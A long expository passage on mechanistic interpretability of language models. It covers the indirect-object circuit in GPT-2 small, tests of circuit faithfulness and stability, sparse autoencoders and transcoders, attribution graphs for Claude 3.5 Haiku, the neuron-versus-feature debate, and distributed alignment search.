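Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit largely by hand. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The task is called indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. On 100,000 examples built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two.

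A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads, in seven classes, that seem to do this.

| Class of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate token | Link the second "John" to the first and signal a repetition |
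| Induction | Produce the same signal by using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | Take over if someone removes the name movers |

The researchers worked backwards from the output. Using path patching, they found three heads that directly raised the logit difference. These heads gave the indirect object an average of 59% of their attention. When the researchers fed them a name, that name was among their top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then used path patching to look for heads that influenced where these three attended, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Further experiments showed that these four heads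 mainly pass on the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

The explanation also predicts that repeating "Mary" will cause errors, because the model would discard it as a repeated name. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" in these sentences, which their explanation doesn't cover.

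The account also leaves out the MLPs, which kept running in all the tests of the circuit. Removing any one of them except the first barely affected performance, but removing all of those after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads move the names around, but not what the MLPs contribute.

### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. To run C alone, they replace the output of every other head with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names.

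A circuit C is faithful if its performance, F(C), is close to that of the full model, F(M). Here F(C) was 3.10 and F(M) was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness alone can't detect a missing duplicate. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough for the right answer. One of them is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the explanation. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after we remove the same parts K from both:

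|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K.

If C is the first sub-circuit and K is all of it, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still answers correctly. This large gap shows that C is incomplete. The 26 heads and their positions allow too many choices of K to test them all, so the researchers sampled. The gaps were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they built K head by head to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the completeness test. The sets that produced the large gaps mixed several classes of heads and had no obvious meaning.

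Minimality requires that, for each head, there is some set K of other heads such that removing the head after removing K changes the performance. All the heads passed, although removing some of them changed performance by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. But the smaller circuit did much worse on the random and whole-class completeness tests, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete explanation.

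### Parts that take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all the name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy the name. They suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Later work found that removing a whole layer can cause similar compensation in the layers after it. This self-repair is also called the Hydra effect.

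Philosophical accounts of causation face the same problem. On a simple version of David Lewis's theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw breaks the bottle, but Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so the theory doesn't count her throw as a cause. A standard solution is to hold the backup fixed. If we stipulate that Billy's rock misses, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) applies this solution to networks.

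In the indirect-object circuit, ordinary patching gave the backup heads a score of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, which reverses their roles in the intact model. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over tests that held various later heads at their original values, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

Usually nobody knows in advance which heads are backups. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets, so testing every set is impossible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues built JuntaLearner, a method that learns which sets of heads are worth patching, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. On Llama-3.1-8B it took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 for exact patching of single heads, but it was slower than exact patching on smaller models. Its circuits were clearly better than those from gradient estimates,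 but with one standard configuration per model they were only about as good as those from exact single-head patching. Holding later heads fixed works for a known case of backup, but it isn't yet a reliable way to find unknown ones, because holding all the eligible later heads fixed during the search made the results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama.

A part can also be necessary without being specific to the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the circuit found for each task and subtracted the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the intended one. One gradient method found circuits in Qwen3-1.7B whose removal was among the most damaging on four of five tasks. But on three of the five, removing the circuit hurt the other tasks more on average than the intended one, because the same general-purpose heads appeared in circuits for different tasks.

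### How the test affects the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices in an ablation test, including the replacement value, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and whether to treat token positions separately. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same set of choices. Varying these choices for the indirect-object circuit moved its score considerably from the published 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes, while keeping token positions separate, raised the typical score well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Resample ablation tended to give lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position lowered them further.

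A circuit's score even depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and dividing first gave much higher scores.

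On individual prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that such extremes are mostly harmless because they tend to occur where the full model has only a weak preference, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero, as in the second prompt above. That seems right for the outliers, but it may not explain the ordinary spread, since scores for the middle half of the prompts also covered a range of up to 50 points.

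Ablation methods can also disagree because they remove different information. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, previously compiled from a known program, that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. An earlier benchmark used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, which lowered the scores of three search methods that used resampling. When the ablations matched, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. Each circuit is correct for its own ablation, so a claim about a circuit is incomplete unless it specifies the ablation.

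### Statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposes three strict tests for an ideal circuit. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half the prompts. In the independence test, the model's performance with the circuit removed should be statistically independent of its original performance. In the minimality test, removing any edge from the circuit should have a larger effect than adding a random path to the circuit and removing an edge from that path.

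Two circuits in compiled models passed all three tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models did. The circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit and the circuit for predicting a later year ("The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19") failed all three. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

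This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head matters. They could choose a different set of heads, K, to remove before testing each head, so a backup head counted as necessary if it mattered once the name movers were gone. Shi and colleagues removed edges from an otherwise intact circuit, where a backup head may be inactive.

The circuits did much better against a weaker standard. The indirect-object and year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model, so they are far from arbitrary even though they fall short of the ideal. Passing the strict tests for equivalence and independence means only that the tests detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often they would miss one. Trying many circuits and reporting the best adds another source of error, because ordinary error bars assume that the experiments were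 fixed in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers bounds that remain valid when researchers use earlier results to choose the next experiment.

### Would the same search find the same circuit again?

Méloux and colleagues treated circuit discovery as statistical estimation and repeated it on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They measured overlap by dividing the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 20 edges each that share 14 have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.56. They tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 to call a circuit stable.

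Some of the variation comes from the network itself. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, an edge's score typically varied between prompts by about half its average. Gradient estimates added so much noise that the variation often exceeded the average. The circuit found also depended on the search settings. On the year task in a small Llama model, two versions of the search gave circuits with almost the same error rate, but one had 10 edges, the other had 28, and they shared only about three (an overlap of 0.09). Whether a network can contain several equally good circuits is a separate question.

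Wu and colleagues traced some of the instability to how integrated gradients weights its steps. The standard method weights every step equally, even if the activation hardly changed during it. Their version, CEAP, weights each step's gradient by how much the activation changed. Circuits found with CEAP from different samples overlapped at least as much as those found with the standard method, and often more, and were about as faithful.

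A better estimate can't remove differences that really exist between prompts. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a grammar task, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the sentence template. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar finding for the indirect-object task. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased prompts, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide such groups. A circuit averaged over several templates may not describe what the model does on any one of them. Since a task can be phrased in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers them all.

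Better search also doesn't help if the faithfulness score ranks the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits by how often each reproduced the full model's answers on new prompts. On four language-model tasks with resample ablation, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. Most of these mistakes were minor, reducing agreement with the full model by one or two percentage points on average. Mistakes could be serious with zero ablation. Among edited versions of the year circuit, the score ranked the worse one higher in 53% of pairs, and picking it reduced agreement by about 26 points on average.

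Geng and colleagues blame the ablation, which feeds the remaining parts inputs they would never normally receive. To test this, they took 100 persistent mistakes and restored some of the excluded signals to their normal values, without changing either circuit. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that, when restored, made the better circuit rank higher, including on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. However, they had up to 50 attempts per case, and their measure of the better circuit also relied on resample ablation. The experiment shows that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit looks better, but it doesn't establish which circuit the intact model uses.

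## Neurons, features and the choice of unit

A circuit of heads and MLPs shows where a computation happens, but often not what is being computed. Patching a whole MLP replaces everything it computes at that position, so we can't tell from the result whether the answer depended on a feature for Texas or on something else in the same layer. Components this large also do many unrelated things on other text, so a description that fits one task may not fit another.

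Researchers can describe a pathway in smaller units instead. Single neurons are the obvious choice because the network already has them, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers usually attribute to superposition. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) argued that heads and neurons are too hard to interpret for many practical uses, and built circuits from learned features, which are directions that a second network finds in the first network's activations.

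### Learning a dictionary of features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that copies an activation vector x through a wide middle layer in which only a few units may be active at once. Each unit has a reading direction and a writing direction. The encoder computes a list of readings f from x and sets small or negative ones to zero. The decoder multiplies each writing direction by its reading and adds up the results to get a copy, x̂. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the writing directions as a dictionary of candidate features. In a standard version, training minimises

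loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + ...)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance.

In the earlier example of superposition, two numbers held three features: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). When A and B are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). An SAE with these three directions reads 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so its copy is (0.25, 0.43), half of the original. The squared error is 0.25. If λ is 0.1, the activity penalty adds 0.1, for a total loss of 0.35. If the SAE gains a fourth direction, D, at (0.5, 0.87), and ignores readings below 0.6, it reads 1 for D and ignores the 0.5 readings for A and B. The copy is then exact and the loss falls to 0.1. The SAE still copies A, B and C perfectly when each occurs alone. But D stands for "A and B together", which may not be a variable that the network uses. The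 loss favors short, accurate descriptions of the activations, and the shortest one may not match the network's own steps.

An SAE describes the activations at one point. A transcoder imitates a step of computation, because it reads the input of an MLP and predicts the output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + sparsity penalty

Its features therefore link a layer's input to its output. We measure how strongly one feature directly affects a later one at the same position by taking the dot product of the first feature's writing direction and the second's reading direction.

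Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders at Anthropic. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. With y for an MLP's true output, ŷ for the prediction and a for a feature's activation, the loss is

Σ over layers ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ over features tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

Here ‖W‖ is the combined length of the feature's writing directions and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, once a feature is strongly active, more activity adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty is therefore roughly a count of active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

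### Building and testing an attribution graph

Swapping the transcoder's predictions for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads. For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. Errors in early layers distort the input to later ones, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement separately for each prompt they study:

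1. Run the original model and store the activations, the attention shares and the rescaling factors from layer normalisation.
2. At each layer and position, add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction.
3. Hold the attention shares and rescaling factors fixed, so that each feature's direct effect on later ones is linear.
4. Draw a node for every input token, active feature, correction from step 2 and likely output token.
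5. Calculate the direct effect of each node on each later node, and draw it as an edge.
6. Delete the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

The result is an attribution graph. The weight of an edge from s to t is the activation of s times the strength of the connection. For example, suppose a feature for Dallas has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a feature for Texas. The edge between them has a weight of 1.2. If the other two edges into the Texas feature have weights of −0.3 and 0.4, the feature's total input is 1.3, and it is active if this exceeds its threshold. The edges therefore account exactly for each feature's input on this prompt. On another prompt, the attention shares change, so the edges change too.

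The corrections appear as error nodes, which send edges to later nodes but receive none, because the method can't trace what produced them. A chain of causes that leads back to an error node stops there.

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes. Researchers then group related features by hand under labels such as "Texas", and most published diagrams show these groups.

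The corrected replacement gives the same outputs as the original by construction, so this match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test the graphs by intervening on the original model. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" and "Analytics" both feed a group that promotes words starting with "DA". To suppress a group of features in the original model, they reversed the sign of its activations, kept the attention shares fixed and let the later layers run. Suppressing either word's features weakened the "DA" group, as the graph predicted.

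Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The tests of individual explanations were lenient, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect and picked the range of layers where the effect was largest.

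Other researchers can now run the procedure on open models. *Circuit-Tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, describes an open-source library for finding such graphs and intervening on their features.

### Capitals, sums and rhymes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the 2025 companion to *Circuit Tracing*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the middle step, because the swap should not have produced California's capital if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. It doesn't rule out a direct link alongside the two-step route. Researchers have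 since found the city-to-state step in small sets of ordinary neurons and changed a model's answer by steering them, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on transcoders.

In the last-digit path for 36 + 59, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the total, with low or moderate precision, at around 92. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to itself in the last digit. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, although adding 6 to itself would suggest 92. The experiments are stronger evidence that the two kinds of path are separate than for any exact account of how each works.

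The features for pairs of digits act as entries in a small lookup table, and the model needs some such intermediate step. A feature's input from two numbers x and y is a sum of a part that depends on x and a part that depends on y. If we write it as f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y), then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature is active, meaning f is above zero, for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The left side is then positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too, which means the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

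Addition also showed how unreliable the labels can be. The researchers had thought the feature for 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", based on examples of ordinary text. They discovered the mistake when they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that seems to represent harmful requests can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every possible input.

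In the rhyming study, researchers looked for planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation* (2026) recounts that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When researchers suppressed both features and injected one for "green", the probable last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases.

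The 70% result shows that the model can build a line towards a word the researchers injected. It is weaker evidence that the model normally plans, since the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. In the rest, either the transcoder missed the features or the model was improvising. The researchers also gave no numerical strength for the injections, which makes the result harder to reproduce. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines and found that they often rhymed successfully but used little planning, which suggests that a good rhyme can come from either planning or improvising.

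The published cases are successes. Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The case against learned features

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes, and it was 0.61 in an example graph from the 18-layer model. The completeness score, which gives credit for partly explained steps, was 0.80. Pruning lowers completeness. For one acronym, the default graph of 55 nodes scored 0.70, while a less heavily pruned one of 236 nodes scored 0.87. In Haiku, even the largest transcoder left a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

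The missing share can matter most on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, the kind of prompt attackers have good reason to write, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

Because the attention shares are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model attended where it did. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered "B". The graph traced this to a feature active on the correct option, but omitted the more interesting step, which was how attention had picked out that option. A later method, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, addresses this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query's position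 and one at the key's. The split is possible because the score is a product of the query and the key.

By default, the graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can be decisive. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model confidently answered a question about an unfamiliar person, we would need to know why those features were inactive.

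Learned features can also divide the computation in unhelpful places. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary breaks one general feature into many specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases from a general one, which can leave the general one covering "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Switching off that feature to test whether the model relies on US cities would give the wrong result for New York. Barez and colleagues add that two dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starting points can contain different features. SAEs can even find interpretable-looking features in untrained networks with random weights.

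Even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee the right pathway. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", single-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, while the cross-layer transcoder put them all in layer 1. The cross-layer transcoder's paths averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the single-layer version. Shorter paths are easier to read, but if the model strengthens "Copenhagen" step by step, the cross-layer graph omits those steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder could reproduce every activation in its training data and still have learned a different function from the model's, which would fail on new inputs.

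*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions whether a direction has a fixed meaning. Hewitt trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, added together, steered towards an unrelated one. A strong intervention along a feature's direction, which several of the tests above used, may therefore do something other than produce more of that feature. Hewitt searched for these vectors on purpose, so they don't show how often ordinary features behave this way.

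### The return to neurons

Researchers could skip the dictionary and its errors if neurons were easier to interpret than previously thought. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that they are in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One circuit appeared to spread a car feature across neurons that detect dogs, for later neurons to recover. According to the essay, no later neuron reads that combination.

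Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, while 99 to 100% were in the new version. In versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds, but these neurons didn't mix unrelated things. This counts against superposition as the cause of the original's hard-to-interpret neurons, since superposition should have produced more mixing in smaller networks.

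For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages change with what counts as related and with how many weak activations one includes. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and doesn't regard it as arbitrary mixing, but someone who saw only the finished neuron, and not how it developed, might count two jobs.

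Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each token, they found only a 2.9% rise in the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

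AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely mentions, say, Colorado, so even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would pass. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and put back activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable, but the test covered only strong activations.

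The results seem to conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who also tried keeping only the strongest neuron activations but found transcoder features substantially easier to interpret than neurons by every measure. But the two groups studied different models and described the neurons differently. Tigges and colleagues used a neuron's place in the circuit as well as the text that activates it.

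Even a few strong neurons per layer can add up to a very long explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-MLP models. In the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, the 7.8% of activations kept did not include those of an expert that processes every token. Including them raised the share to about 18%, or 12% with a more efficient way of choosing neurons.

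The counts of 286,000 neurons and Haiku's 235 active features are not directly comparable, because they meet different standards. The neurons preserve nearly all of the model's predictions, while the features have a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Explaining one answer may also take far fewer neurons than preserving everything the model does on a token. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

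Another critic on the same forum, testingthewaters (2026), asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts Goodfire used. A description that works on familiar documents might fail on gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. People most need an explanation of what the model does on these inputs, and the scrambled request for malware shows that transcoders can fail on them too.

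In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. Since a neuron always adds the same vector, it can respond to unrelated inputs and still make a consistent contribution. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. They interpreted these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which links directions inside a model to words, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

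This claim is narrower than saying that 99% of neurons have one meaning. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't tell us whether the model was representing software or scripture, so a pathway must also include the neurons that activated it. Facts usually involved many neurons, and Shone and Dunlap generally had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But these neurons mostly represented related concepts, so we can still interpret a fact that is spread across many neurons.

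Neurons have proved useful without extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

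## Finding an algorithm's variables inside a network

Researchers who look for circuits or features start with the network and then name what they find. They can instead write down an algorithm that might solve the task and search the network for the algorithm's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". It suits questions like the one about the two adders, where we already know what a carry is and want to know whether the network computes one.

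Researchers first looked for an algorithm's variables by testing one group of neurons after another. This is slow, and it fails when a variable lies along a direction that many neurons share. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn the directions.

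### Distributed alignment search

The search for one variable works as follows:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal model and choose one of its variables, such as the carry.
2. Choose a layer and token position in the network, and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable.
3. Draw many pairs of inputs, each with a base and a source. For each pair, work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if the variable had its value from the source. This is the counterfactual answer.
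4. Start with a random rotation of the activations and take k of the rotated directions as the candidate subspace.
5. Run the network on both inputs, replace the base's readings in the subspace with the source's, and let the rest of the network run.
6. Adjust the rotation to make the counterfactual answer more probable, without changing the network's weights. Repeat steps 5 and 6.
7. Measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs.

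The swap in step 5 is

new h = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

The columns of R are the k directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and Rᵀh gives the readings along them. Step 6 minimises

loss = −average of log p(counterfactual answer | base input, new h)

A pair contributes 1.61 to the average if the network gives the counterfactual answer a probability of 0.2 after the swap, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

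Suppose the earlier model, whose two units hold X1 and X2 after a rotation by 20 degrees, answers "yes" when the units add up to more than 1.8. On the input (1, 1), the units are 1.28 and 0.60, so it answers "yes". On (1, 0), they are 0.94 and −0.34. X1 is 1 in both inputs, so copying it from the (1, 0) run into the (1, 1) run should change nothing. But copying the first unit gives 0.94 and 0.60, which add up to 1.54, and the answer wrongly changes to "no". The search has to find the direction (0.94, −0.34). The activations have a component of 1 along it on both inputs, so swapping that component leaves them unchanged. Gradient descent moves the candidate direction towards this one because wrong answers raise the loss.

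Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network trained on the pairs task. For the algorithm that first compares the members of each pair, the best rotation of the first hidden layer reached an IIA of 100%, while the best match to groups of neurons reached 73%. An algorithm that only stores the first object and does everything else in the last step scored about 50%, which is chance. They reported these scores on the pairs used to train the rotation, so they are weaker evidence than scores on new pairs.

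Even a subspace with a perfect score may not store the variable it was tested for. In a second experiment, a BERT language model judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for whether the first word implies the second. Geiger and colleagues then searched inside that subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into parts representing the identities of the two words. The model seemed to store both words there, rather than the relation between them. On the pairs task, the same check scored about 50%, so the network trained on that task does seem to store sameness itself.

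Researchers also have to choose k, the size of the subspace, by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that learns k along with the rotation.

### Months as numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to study how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model seems to treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. It does not seem to move six steps around a circle, even though it arranges the months in one.

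The researchers tested months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions. For each task, they searched separately for three variables at the last token: the starting value, the offset and the result. If they had found the starting value, copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

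Just before the MLP in layer 18, IIA was above 95% for the starting value and the offset on the three cyclic tasks. Just after it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points and IIA for the result reached 100%, so this MLP appears to combine the two inputs. Probes couldn't reliably find a circle of months, weekdays or hours at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the result had appeared.

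These searches located the calculation but did not show whether the model was counting in twelves or adding ordinary numbers. To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied results between tasks. If the model stores both results as ordinary numbers, copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question should make it answer "February". At layer 18, copying produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on every cyclic task. On months, it did so about as often as the model answers questions correctly without any copying.

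In the opposite direction, copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem should give 14. Such swaps gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. The extra 100 may appear because month questions never require the model to represent hundreds. Results of 9 and 21 both correspond to September but produced different numbers after the swap, so the model had not yet converted them to a month. The model had often found the right sum even when it answered a month question incorrectly. The swap revealed the correct sum for 63% of these questions, such as 30 for "twenty months after October".

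The cross-task results are stronger evidence than a high IIA because the search fitted each subspace to only one task, and its loss did not reward turning 14 into February.

Feucht and colleagues also traced how the MLP adds. The model represents a sum by its positions on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, 14 and 4 share a position on the circle with period 10 but not on the one with period 20. About 0.2% of the neurons in the layer's MLP, 28 in total, write most of this information. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%.

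Moving an activation to a different position on these circles also changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, which suggests that later layers also use other information. The study tested one model, only on questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how the model converts 14 to February.

### A swap can create its own pathway

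DAS looks for any swap that produces the right answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can succeed along a direction the network doesn't normally use.

For a swap to work, the two inputs' activations must differ along the direction, and moving along it must change the output. A direction can meet both conditions by combining a disconnected direction, along which activations vary with the input but don't affect the output, with a dormant one, along which activations could affect the output but normally stay constant.

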